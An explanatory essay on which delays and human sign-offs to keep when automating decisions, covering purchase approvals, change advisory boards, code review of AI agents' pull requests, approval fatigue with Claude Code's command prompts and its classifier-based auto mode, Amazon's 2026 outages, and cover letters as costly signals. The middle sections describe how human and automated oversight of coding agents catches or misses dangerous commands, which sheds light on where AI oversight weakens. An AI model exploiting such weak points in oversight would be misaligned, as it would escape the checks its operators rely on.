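# Which delays and human checkpoints to keep when automating decisions

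## What friction in a decision process is and what it can do

Organisations make most of their recurring decisions through a fixed series of steps. When a bank decides on a loan or a company decides on a purchase, someone fills in a form, someone else reads it, the file waits, and a manager signs. When an organisation automates such a procedure, software takes over some of the steps, and the people running the project often drop others that look like waste, usually waiting periods, review meetings and signatures. Some of these steps did nothing, but others caught mistakes or limited the number of requests, and nobody had recorded this because nobody had needed to. It is hard to tell which steps are useful before removing them.

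In a hypothetical but ordinary purchase, a maintenance supervisor at a factory spends twenty minutes filling in a request for a new pump and attaching two suppliers' quotes. The request sits in a manager's queue for two days before the manager spends five minutes reading it and signs. The purchasing department handles requests on Thursdays, so the file sits for three more days. A buyer then spends ten minutes checking the supplier against an approved list and places the order. The purchase takes five days, but people work on it for only thirty-five minutes. Either the manager or the buyer could stop it.

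Real processes can be more lopsided than that. In *Reengineering Work*, the management consultant Hammer (1990) reported one insurer's estimate that an application spent 22 days in process while staff worked on it for 17 minutes. Even counting only eight-hour days, that is under 0.2% of the elapsed time. Software that speeds up those 17 minutes barely shortens the total time, so reformers target the waiting and checking instead. But the ratio doesn't show whether anything useful happened during the wait, such as the supervisor discovering that the old pump was repairable.

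Friction is anything in a decision process that requires time or effort before the decision takes effect, including forms, queues and signatures. A checkpoint is a point where someone can stop a decision, change it or send it back. A sign-off is a checkpoint where a named person must approve the decision before the process continues.

A step's stated purpose is the reason an organisation gives for it, and its function is what it actually contributes, whether or not anyone intended it. The two can easily differ. If the manager signs every request unread, the stated purpose is still to control spending, but the step is a nominal review, which exists on paper and has no realistic chance of changing the decision. The signature may still have a function if supervisors avoid making silly requests because they don't know that the manager never reads them.

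### What a step can do

In the pump example, friction could be doing any of the following:

- Catching errors: the manager notices that the factory already has a spare pump in the store.
- Gathering evidence: the supervisor has to find two quotes, and without the form nobody would have compared prices.
- Limiting volume: each request costs some effort, so people make fewer of them.
- Screening by cost: supervisors with a weak case don't think it worth the paperwork, and those with a strong case do.
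- Giving time to reconsider: the supervisor withdraws the request during the two-day wait.
- Spreading knowledge: the manager learns which machines keep failing.
- Fixing responsibility: when the purchase turns out badly, there is a named person who approved it.
- Allowing refusal: a buyer who thinks the order improper can decline to place it.

One signature can serve several of these functions at once. Software that compares the request with the stock list replaces the error check and probably does it better, but nothing ensures that the other functions continue.

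### Two opposed defaults

Quite often nobody knows what a step does. There are two famous answers to what a reformer should do then.

G. K. Chesterton made the case for caution in a chapter of his book *The Thing* (1929). The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* identifies that chapter as the origin of a saying John F. Kennedy once copied into a notebook. In Chesterton's example, a reformer comes upon a fence across a road and says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A more intelligent reformer refuses and tells him to go away and think, because he may get permission to destroy the fence only once he can explain its use. Somebody took the trouble to build the fence, so somebody had a reason, and a person who can't see one is more likely to have missed something than to have discovered a foolish decision. In the longer passage, which Muehlenberg (2022) reprints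 in *On Chesterton's Fence*, a reformer who knows the history may well conclude that the fence's purposes were bad or that it no longer serves them.

Hammer, unlike Chesterton, presumed against keeping existing procedures. Companies were buying computers and using them to speed up these procedures, and Hammer told them to obliterate the procedures and start over. His advice rests on a historical claim that contradicts Chesterton's: "Many of our procedures were not designed at all; they just happened." A company sends its foreign accounts to the corner desk because Mary, who spoke French, sat there twenty years earlier. An insurer's regional offices keep sending reports to head office, where staff file them and never use them.

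Hammer's best-known case is Ford, whose North American accounts payable department employed more than 500 people, who spent most of their time on mismatches between the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice. Ford abolished the invoice. A clerk at the receiving dock now looked up each delivery in a database and sent back anything nobody had ordered, and payment for the rest was automatic. The number of data items to match fell from 14 to three, and headcount fell by 75% where Ford introduced the new process. The idea spread fast, and in a 1994 survey by the consultancy CSC Index, cited in Balachandran's *Business Process Reengineering*, 69% of US companies had a reengineering initiative under way.

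Ford kept a check by moving the comparison to the loading dock, where a clerk could refuse a wrong delivery before anyone owed money for it. Hammer also told redesign teams to find out why a form exists before changing it. He wanted them to ask whether a manager's signature on a purchase request is a control or a decision, and what would happen if the manager saw only requests above $500. The two writers therefore agree that a team should ask why a step exists, but they disagree about whether to keep it when nobody knows.

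An organisation that always follows Chesterton's rule keeps paying for every step whose creator left without explaining it. At one manufacturer in Hammer's article, minor purchases made up some 35% of orders, and processing such an order often cost more than the goods. The rule also puts too much weight on origins. Knowing why somebody introduced a step in 1985 isn't enough to know what it does now, because a step can outlive its original reason and take on a different function.

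Hammer's rule fails in a way that is harder to see. He says reengineering can't proceed in small and cautious steps and calls it "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result." But if a company changes everything at once and its losses then rise, it can't tell which of the discarded steps had been holding them down. The article offers little evidence about such losses. At Mutual Benefit Life, a single case manager took over applications that had passed through as many as 19 people in five departments, and typical turnaround fell from between 5 and 25 days to between two and five. Hammer reports the time saved and the positions eliminated, but not whether the company accepted worse risks afterwards. He also remarks that most of the processes companies did design date from the 1950s and were meant to restrain overambitious growth. Those processes had a function, limiting volume, and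 whether a company can now do without it depends on the company.

### Friction on purpose, and friction as a burden

More recent writers want to add friction, not just preserve what exists. The most systematic of them is the legal scholar Brett Frischmann. In *Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, he and Benesch argue that the drive to remove friction for efficiency's sake harms society in hidden ways. They propose rules that would restore some friction, such as a delay before a social media post appears. An article by Frischmann and Moshe Vardi, reviewed in Jotwell, extends the approach to the contracts people click through online. In *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, an interview with Speculative Friction, Frischmann said that slowing people down is only a means of giving them time to think, and that no one wants speed bumps every five yards.

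Renée Richardson Gosline, a behavioural scientist at MIT, makes a similar case for office work. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* describes a writing task at the consultancy Accenture in which a moderate amount of highlighting led staff to scrutinise AI-generated text more closely without adding much time. In UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, Gosline observes that people get used to friction, so a prompt that makes them think this month may do nothing next year. She also observes that people often don't notice when friction improves their work. For someone deciding whether to remove a step, user complaints and the step's early success are therefore both weak evidence of whether it still helps. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) recommends treating friction as a design material but adds that not all of it is productive.

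The case against friction starts with how much of it there is. According to the legal scholar Sunstein (2019) in *Sludge and Ordeals*, the US government imposed 9.78 billion hours of paperwork on Americans in 2015. That is roughly thirty hours per resident. He calls much of this "sludge", friction that cuts people off from licences, programmes and benefits. He grants that it can have legitimate uses: keeping out people who don't qualify, checking impulsive choices, protecting privacy, directing benefits to those who most need them, and giving officials information. In most cases, though, he finds these defences "far more attractive in principle than in practice", and he wants public and private institutions to audit their sludge routinely.

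Rationing is the weakest of the five, because friction limits volume no matter who drops out. It screens well only if the effort is easier for the people who ought to get through. This difference makes an action a costly signal, and the standard example is a job application that takes real work. A long benefits form can instead be harder for the people it should let through. Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, divide the burden into learning that a programme exists and what it requires, complying with the paperwork, and the psychological strain of dealing with the state. People with the fewest resources and the greatest needs may struggle most with these burdens, so the queue gets shorter partly because some of the people the programme is for drop out.

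Burdens in a decision process are sometimes deliberate. The Russell Sage Foundation's *New Book*, a notice of Herd and Moynihan's earlier study *Administrative Burden*, summarises their finding that the burdens citizens regularly meet result from deliberate policy choices. A later journal issue from the foundation is less sweeping, describing some burdens as unintentional and others as barriers that officials construct to limit claims. A step built to limit claims performs its function well, so finding out what a step does is not in itself a reason to keep it.

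These camps disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. By "friction", Frischmann and Gosline mostly mean a small delay that someone about to act can get past in seconds, while Sunstein, Herd and Moynihan mean hours of work for someone seeking something the law already entitles them to. Because the word covers both, it is more useful to quantify the particular step than to take a general attitude towards friction.

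### What a checkpoint is worth

For a checkpoint whose job is to catch errors, the value per decision is

V = p·c·L − f·(1−p)·K − w − D

Here p is the share of decisions reaching the checkpoint that are wrong, and the catch rate c is the share of those wrong decisions that the checkpoint stops or corrects. L is the loss avoided by each catch. On the cost side, f is the share of good decisions that the checkpoint wrongly stops, K is the cost of each wrongful stop, w is the price of the reviewer's time, and D is the cost of the delay.

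Suppose 2% of a company's purchase requests are mistakes. A manager catches 40% of these, and each catch saves £5,000. The manager also blocks 1% of sound requests, which costs £200 each time. For each request, reading it costs £15 and the delay costs £5. The company then automates drafting requests, and the share of mistakes falls to 0.5% while everything else stays the same.

| Per request | p = 2% | p = 0.5% |
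|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided | £40.00 | £10.00 |
| Good requests stopped | −£1.96 | −£1.99 |
| Reviewer's time | −£15.00 | −£15.00 |
| Delay | −£5.00 | −£5.00 |
| Value of the checkpoint | +£18.04 | −£11.99 |

The manager's signature goes from earning about £18 per request to losing about £12, though the manager does nothing differently. It breaks even at an error rate of about 1.1%. This is the serious argument for dropping human checks as automation improves, and it is correct on these numbers.

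Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz built the basic version of this calculation in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), where fallible reviewers choose among good and bad projects. Their later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), shows that a committee that requires wider agreement to approve a project lets fewer bad ones through but also rejects more good ones. So c and f tend to rise together, which the formula doesn't show, and an organisation that tells its reviewers to be stricter has to count the extra good projects they reject as well as the extra bad ones they catch.

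*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) presents a closely related model in which the reviewer chooses how much to check. It models checking as a search that takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. If a found error takes ten minutes to repair and a missed one takes up 600 minutes later, checking is not worth the time below an error rate of about 0.85%. Above that threshold, a well-informed reviewer checks less as the incoming work improves, so the error rate after review stays at about 0.85%. Better automation then speeds up the work without reducing the rate of errors that remain.

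The reviewer doesn't have to check everything, either. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested several AI models on six document tasks typical of regulated finance. When the tool didn't indicate its confidence, people had to review all of its output because they had no basis for triage (choosing which cases to handle when they can't handle them all). When it cited its sources and stated a confidence, they could review 49% and usually keep the remaining errors within a 1% tolerance. If the manager in the example could skip half the requests that safely, and every mistake fell in the half still under review, the loss of £12 would shrink to about £1. The second condition is optimistic. On summaries of real company filings, stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

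### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses the error rate observed while the checkpoint exists. Some requests are sound only because the people submitting them expect a manager to look. This deterrence effect disappears along with the check. In the automated case, if the share of mistakes rose from 0.5% to 0.74% once the manager stopped looking, the extra losses would cancel the whole £12 saving. That is about one more bad purchase in every 400, which few companies would notice in their accounts.

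Automation also tends to lower the catch rate, because it gives each reviewer more cases and hurried reviewers catch less. At the original 2% error rate, the checkpoint is no longer worthwhile once the catch rate drops below about 22%. Trust can lower the catch rate too. In an experiment with an AI model as the reviewer, Lijo understated the drafts' error rate by a factor of ten. The reviewer then checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. It is unclear whether people would react as sharply, but one would expect the effect to be in the same direction. Most organisations know neither the error rate nor the catch rate at their own checkpoints, and have to measure them deliberately, for instance by planting known errors.

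L is an average loss, and automation can change the kinds of losses being averaged. Clerks make scattered mistakes, while a faulty rule in a program causes the same mistake in every case it applies to, so errors can become rarer but more expensive. At an error rate of 0.5%, the checkpoint pays again if the average loss is above roughly £11,000. But it will only catch such failures if it is independent, using different information or reasoning from the step it checks, so a manager who reads only the software's own summary is unlikely to catch them.

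A company or agency calculating V will include its reviewers' wages but may well leave out the afternoon an applicant loses. The formula also omits people who gave up before submitting anything, because it counts only the decisions that arrive.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits several of the functions listed earlier. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a proposal from the Santander bank's AI laboratory, tries to fill part of this gap. It scores each role from 0 to 1 on four things: the loss of unwritten know-how, the loss of a fallback when systems fail, exposure to future regulation, and damage to trust. Any score of 0.70 or more blocks full automation. A British loan-approval role scores about 0.85 on regulatory exposure, so under this scheme software executes the decision and a person supervises. The scores are best read as a checklist, because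 the laboratory set the weights by internal consensus, as the paper acknowledges, and applied the scheme to stylised roles rather than to automation projects with known outcomes.

It may be more honest to leave such functions unpriced and ask whether they are worth what the company pays for them. At a net loss of £12 a request and 10,000 requests a year, the manager's signature costs the company about £120,000 a year before counting these functions. Somebody who knows the factory can judge whether that is a fair price for a manager who understands where the money goes and has the standing to say no. The power to refuse is the hardest of these to judge, because it may go unused for years, and the records from those years would look the same if it were worthless.

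## Software releases: approval boards, code review and Amazon's added checks

Software development is a good place to study checkpoints because programmers' tools log every approval, comment and delay. Few factories keep comparable records of their managers' decisions. A bank can count the software changes its reviewers rejected last year, and researchers can read the discussion of thousands of changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The logs don't show what share of bad changes reviewers catch, because the ones they miss turn up later as outages and bug reports that somebody has to trace back to the change.

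### The path of a code change

A programmer who wants to fix a shop's checkout page edits a copy of the code and runs some tests. She then opens a pull request, which proposes merging her edits into the shared version and shows the changed lines beside a written description. Software runs a larger set of tests. A colleague reads the change, asks questions, and either approves it or sends it back. After the merge, someone still has to deploy the code, or put it on the live system customers use. If it causes problems there, engineers can roll it back to the previous version.

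At many large firms, especially banks, a change advisory board must approve changes before deployment. The board is a committee of managers and specialists that typically meets on a schedule and considers many changes in one meeting. Its members mostly read a description of what the change is for, which systems it affects, when it will go out and how to undo it, while the colleague who reviews the change reads the code. Board members are more independent of the team than that colleague is, but they know less about the change.

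### Approval boards

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams about how they work and how their releases turn out. In its 2019 results, teams that needed approval from a board or a senior manager outside the team tended to deliver software more slowly. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes.

It also found support for an explanation of how such approval could make failures more likely. If approval takes a week, a team saves up its changes and releases them together. A release of forty changes is more likely to break something than a release of one, and when it does, engineers have to work out which of the forty caused the failure. DORA warns against responding to outages by adding approvals, because the added delay makes releases bigger.

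Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, raised similar doubts in *Implementing technology change*, which uses records from a sample of financial firms covering more than a million changes made in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year. Yet 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The regulator concluded that this "raises questions over the effectiveness" of boards as a safeguard.

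The data don't show how many failures approval boards and extra scrutiny prevent. DORA's finding is a correlation. A company with old, fragile systems has more reason to set up a board and will also have more failures, so a board that prevented many of them could still look useless in a survey. The FCA's comparison has a similar problem. Firms give major changes extra scrutiny because those changes are riskier, and the 3.8% was measured with that scrutiny in place. Nobody knows what the figure would have been without it.

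The 90% approval rate is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a board considers 100 major changes and rejects ten, and 3.8% of the other 90, or three to four changes, cause incidents. If the board picked the ten at random, it caught about 10% of the bad changes. If all ten would have caused incidents, it caught about 75%. The same approval rate could come from a useless board or a rather good one, and the firm can only tell which it has by finding out what was wrong with the ten rejected changes.

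An approval board that never rejects a change may still deter careless work, if engineers test more thoroughly or write a proper plan for undoing the change because they expect the board to examine it. If this effect is strong, the board will have almost nothing to reject, and its minutes will look the same as those of a board that nobody takes seriously. A firm could test for the effect by exempting some changes from the board's approval, ideally at random, and checking whether engineers prepare those less carefully.

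Emergency changes come closest to such a comparison in the FCA's data. Firms shorten the review for these changes, and 1.5% caused a new incident, slightly below the average for all changes. This rate doesn't establish that the normal review adds nothing. As the FCA points out, an incident is often already open when engineers make an emergency change, so new problems may not be recorded separately. People may also be more careful when they know they are working in a hurry.

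In the same review, firms that released smaller changes more often had fewer incidents, which fits DORA's explanation. But firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year also did better than firms with newer ones, so the review isn't evidence against oversight in general. The case against using approval boards to catch errors is still fairly good, because they certainly delay releases and neither a survey of teams nor a large set of incident records shows a benefit.

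The FCA suggests that many boards perform "flight control". Like an air traffic controller, who clears nearly every plane to land but keeps two from using the runway at once, these boards approve nearly every change but prevent conflicts between them. For example, a board can prevent a failure without rejecting a change by stopping the payments team from changing a database on the night the accountants are using it. DORA would keep boards for this kind of coordination and for decisions that trade speed against business risk, and leave detailed checking to colleagues and automated tests.

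Having a second person approve changes also guards against fraud. Regulators commonly require segregation of duties, meaning that someone other than the author must approve a change, so that no individual controls it from start to finish. A bank programmer who could write and release code alone could write code that pays him. Rejection rates don't measure this deterrent effect, since a would-be thief who expects a colleague to read the code will probably not submit it. DORA advises meeting the requirement through review by a colleague, with the approval recorded in the team's development software, which lets the firm drop the board's approval.

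### What a colleague's review does

That relies heavily on the colleague. The best-known study of what colleagues do in a review is *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), in which Bacchelli and Bird examined the practice at Microsoft. They watched 17 developers and testers review real changes and interviewed them, sorted 570 review comments into categories by hand, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

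Most people there thought of review as a way to find defects, and 44% of the programmers ranked this as their first reason for it. Only 78 of the 570 comments (14%) were about defects, mostly small logic errors such as a case the programmer had forgotten. More than twice as many comments (165) suggested improvements, like making code easier to read or deleting unused parts. One senior developer had seen quite a few reviews in which someone commented on formatting and missed a security problem.

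The 14% is a share of comments, not the share of defects that reviewers caught. The study didn't count the defects they missed, and one comment that closes a security hole can be worth more than fifty about variable names. The study does offer a good explanation for the shortage of deep comments, which is that reviewers often don't understand the change well enough. Programmers said that finding defects takes more understanding than any other goal of review. Of those surveyed, 91% said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know the files give different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. Reviewers who don't know the code can still comment on its formatting, but their chance of catching defects depends a great deal on how well they know it.

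Review also served purposes that a count of defects would miss. All but one of the people interviewed brought up learning, although the interviewers hadn't planned to ask about it. One developer added his whole team's mailing list as an optional reviewer so that everyone would know about the change before he made it. A manager valued review because it trains backups for parts of the code that only one or two experts understand. Another said the "discipline of explaining your code to your peers" leads people to write better code, which means that review also deters poor work.

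The evidence for these benefits comes mostly from what people said about their own work. Only 12 of the 570 comments explicitly passed on knowledge, but people can also learn by reading a change without commenting on it. If a company hands code review to software that finds more defects, its defect figures will improve, but it may not notice for years that only one person understands a system such as billing.

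### When agents write the code

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task, writes the code and often opens the pull request. It speeds up the work but, as at Hammer's insurer, doesn't shorten the waiting. In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower*, the software executive Avery Pennarun (apenwarr, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that each layer of approval makes a process ten times slower, counting waiting time. By this rule, a bug fix that takes half an hour to write takes five hours if a colleague has to review it, about a week if a team of architects must first approve a design, and about three months if another team has to schedule the work.

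This is an opinion, and Pennarun knows of no theory behind it, but it is useful for showing where the time goes. With his numbers, an agent that writes the fix in three minutes instead of thirty cuts the total from five and a half hours to just over five. The factor of ten isn't constant, though. In the studies of agents' pull requests described below, median waits range from under an hour to more than thirteen hours.

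Pennarun also doubts that a second layer of inspection catches as many defects as it should. If two inspectors each caught 90% of defects independently, only 1% would get through. In practice, their checks aren't independent. The first inspector relaxes because the second is there, and the second doesn't look too hard because finding a defect means getting a colleague into trouble.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that AI agents opened in popular GitHub projects in 2025, and 61% of them had no recorded review. Other AI agents often did the remaining reviews alone, and people took part in reviewing only about 16% of all the pull requests. Some maintainers (the people who look after a project) may have read the code without leaving a comment. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), which covers the same number of agent pull requests, found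 that maintainers merged 71.5% of them. The median time to a decision was less than an hour for OpenAI's Codex, compared with nine hours for an agent called Devin and 13 for GitHub's Copilot.

The lack of human review for AI agents' code may have been temporary. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked merged pull requests over time. In mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for code that people wrote. But in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the agent the task. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

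Agarwal and colleagues compared how much independent review agents' code and human code now get, and found that the result depended on whether they counted the developer who assigns the agent a task, reads the result and merges it as the code's author. For segregation of duties, that developer should surely count as the author, because the rule exists to prevent one person from controlling a change from start to finish.

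Reviewers' habits may also change with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, over about seven months. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, comments on specific lines fell by 22%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

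Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't simply become lenient. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller either. Yu and colleagues think the most likely cause is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect just as closely, and the drop in comments suggests that they inspected less closely.

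That argument is weaker than it looks. Reviewers comment when they find something to object to, so if the agents improved during those months, as they may well have, comments would fall even if reviewers read carefully. It can also be sensible to check better work less, as Lijo's model implied. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality over time, so their data don't show how many bugs got through. The effect is also modest. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found the same rise in approvals and put it at a quarter of a standard deviation, which may be too small to show in the wording of reviewers' comments.

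There is better evidence that maintainers still tell some bad changes from good ones. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) identified 406 pull requests whose description didn't match the code. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of these and 80.0% of the rest. A difference remained after controlling for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent.

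It is less clear that close reading was responsible. The mismatched pull requests averaged fewer reviews than the others (0.42 against 0.74). *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that agents' failed pull requests had most often been abandoned, meaning they got little or no human attention before somebody closed them. According to research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), most rejected agent pull requests were closed without a comment on any specific line. When reviewers did comment, the usual problem was code that didn't work. A lot of this rejection looks like triage, which saves maintainers time but presumably loses some good changes.

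When people do engage with agents' code, they take longer to review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code that people wrote. The number of changes waiting for a proper review has also gone up a lot.

### Approving an agent's commands

Developers who use agents also face a much smaller checkpoint many times a day. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked users for approval by default before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an early Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of the requests. The figure was 97% by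 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Like the approval boards' 90%, the 97% approval rate is ambiguous on its own. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. But Anthropic also measured how often testers stopped dangerous commands. According to a blog post by Hyrax, a software vendor, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

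The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. Hyrax calls this approval fatigue. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not why testers let about five in six dangerous commands through when they had only just started. Perhaps they couldn't tell what the commands would do, which would fit Bacchelli and Bird's finding that understanding is the hard part of code review. If so, sending people fewer requests wouldn't help much unless the requests were also easier to understand.

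Users behave quite differently when the agent presents a plan before starting, rejecting 39% of plans. Many of these rejections must be matters of taste, so the figure doesn't measure the share of errors users catch either. Still, with that many rejections, the review is clearly more than a formality.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team customers, though enterprise customers still have to switch it on. The company reports that this automatic mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents run longer without stopping, and people in a test may guard a machine less carefully than they would their own. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for either to explain easily. Some users were also already skipping manual review. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development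 but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

The change has drawbacks that these percentages don't measure. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and everyone in automatic mode relies on the same program, so they are all exposed to the same errors. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted the mode ship about 25% more pull requests, though keen users probably adopted it first, which would explain some of the increase. Colleagues have to review the extra pull requests, so some of the work removed at one checkpoint moves to the next.

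### Sorting changes by risk

Reviewers who can't read every change properly can choose which ones to read. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake and recommends flagging high-risk changes early for additional scrutiny. Some firms were doing this before agents arrived. *Automated Change Management* (Paul, 2022) describes a system at the bank Morgan Stanley that assesses the risk of each change from development data and approves changes automatically on that basis. Paul reported better delivery and lower risk, but he is an executive presenting his own bank's project. Individual developers also choose which work to check more closely. In Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer uses automatic mode for all the code he writes but goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews other people's pull requests for him.

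Sorting by risk is only as good as the estimate of risk. Ahuja's tests on financial documents showed that it can fail badly when the estimate is a model's own stated confidence. Software teams have better signals that don't require the agent to detect its own errors, such as which systems a change affects, how large it is and how quickly they could undo it.

In SE Radio's *Marc Brooker on spec driven AI dev* (2026), Brooker, a senior engineer at Amazon's cloud business AWS, proposes that people focus on writing a precise specification of what the software should do, instead of on the finished code. The specification then guides both the agent's code and the automated tests of it, so that nobody depends on reading every line. As with the plans that Claude Code's users readily reject, people can object while the proposal is still short enough to understand. This leaves open who would notice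 an error in the specification itself.

### Amazon in March 2026

Amazon became the best-known reported case of a company putting human checks back. Its shopping site had four serious incidents in the first week of March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, drawing on other outlets' reports of internal documents, attributes about 120,000 lost orders on 2 March to wrong delivery times at checkout. An outage of about six hours on 5 March reportedly led to another 6.3 million lost orders.

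The Financial Times then obtained an email and a briefing for Amazon's weekly meeting on retail technology. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that the site's availability "has not been good recently". Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* reports that the briefing described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their features. One contributing factor was new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

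*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treadwell planned to introduce "controlled friction", a phrase from documents CNBC obtained, for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. It adds that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted the reference to generative AI from the briefing before the meeting. Later reports described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers, with additional approvals, fuller documentation and automated reliability checks.

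Amazon rejected much of this in a public correction, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

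Both sides agree that the outages happened, that the meeting discussed them and that bad advice from an AI tool played some part in one. They disagree about the senior sign-off. It is less clear whether they disagree about the reset, because Amazon's denial refers to a requirement "for engineers working with AI tools". Amazon could have required extra approvals for every change to 335 critical systems, whoever or whatever wrote the code, without contradicting that denial. How much AI contributed to the longer run of incidents also remains in dispute, as does the role of Amazon's job cuts, which included 16,000 corporate posts in January. Engineers told the Financial Times that they were handling more urgent incidents because of the cuts, and Techzine notes that Amazon denies the connection.

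By the formula for a checkpoint's value, extra review of such systems is easy to justify if it works. Even at a dollar of profit per order, 6.3 million lost orders would pay for 63,000 reviews at $100 each, though some of those customers no doubt came back the next day. Whether review would work depends on the failure. In the incident Amazon describes, a senior engineer would have had to know that the wiki was out of date to catch the mistake, and one who checked the same wiki would have approved it. Amazon concluded that its systems let one user's error spread further than it should have. The fix for that is a technical limit on how far an error can spread, which a reviewer's approval does not provide.

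DORA's warning about adding process after an outage applies here too. The reported reset at least covered only the most critical systems and was set to last 90 days. But that is a short time to judge a measure meant to prevent rare events. If the site stayed up, the approvals may have helped, or the engineers may have been more careful because they were being watched.

The 90 days would have run out in June, but no news outlet seems to have reported whether Amazon kept the extra approvals, dropped them or replaced them with automated checks. In October the company published a memo to its engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, introduced by Terkowitz (2026). In the memo, Amazon says it wants to judge engineers by long-term outcomes, but admits that in some cases it has measured AI use and the number of code changes and reviews instead. It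 calls these measures deeply flawed and warns that they could do harm if managers turned them into targets. A target for the number of reviews would be especially bad, because engineers could meet it fastest by approving changes without reading them.

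## Job applications: effort as evidence of ability

In hiring, unlike in code review or board approval, some sorting happens before anyone examines the work, because applying takes effort and some people decide that a particular job isn't worth it. An employer can therefore learn something from the effort put into an application before checking the claims in it. AI models that write a decent letter in seconds remove that effort, and economists have unusually good data on what happened next in one labour market.

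### Why only some people write the letter

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic of costly signals in 1973. Most later work on it has been about education, but it applies equally well to cover letters. Suppose a company hires programmers for small jobs. Half the applicants are able programmers, whose work is worth $200 to the company, and half are less able, whose work is worth $100. The company can't see ability, but it can see whether a letter is tailored to the job. It believes that tailored letters come from able programmers, and pays accordingly.

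The able programmer quickly sees what the job involves and writes the letter in an hour of her time, worth $40. The less able one puzzles over the job description and needs three hours.

| | Able programmer | Less able programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a tailored letter | $40 | $120 |
| Pay with the letter, minus its cost | $160 | $80 |
| Pay without it | $100 | $100 |
| Better choice | Write it | Don't |

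Only able programmers write tailored letters, so the company's belief turns out to be right, even if the letters contain no useful information about programming.

Now suppose AI writes the letter for free. Both programmers send one, and the company knows only that half of its applicants are able, so it pays everybody the average, $150. Nobody gains by leaving out the letter, because the company would take that as a sign of low ability. The able programmer ends up with $150 instead of $160, and the less able one with $150 instead of $100.

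The letter separates the two programmers only if it costs the less able one more than the $100 it earns, so the signal would fail well before the cost reached zero. If a tool cut the writing time by three quarters, the letter would cost the more able programmer $10 and the less able one $30. That is still three times as much for the less able programmer, but both would write it.

The company breaks even with or without letters, and the two programmers together are $40 better off without them because nobody spends an hour writing one. Apart from taking up that hour, the letters only changed who got the money, since both programmers get work either way. When thirty people apply for one job, losing the signal can also change who gets hired.

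### What a tailored letter was worth

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers around the world respond with a price and a short written proposal. They analyzed 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. They split the data at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

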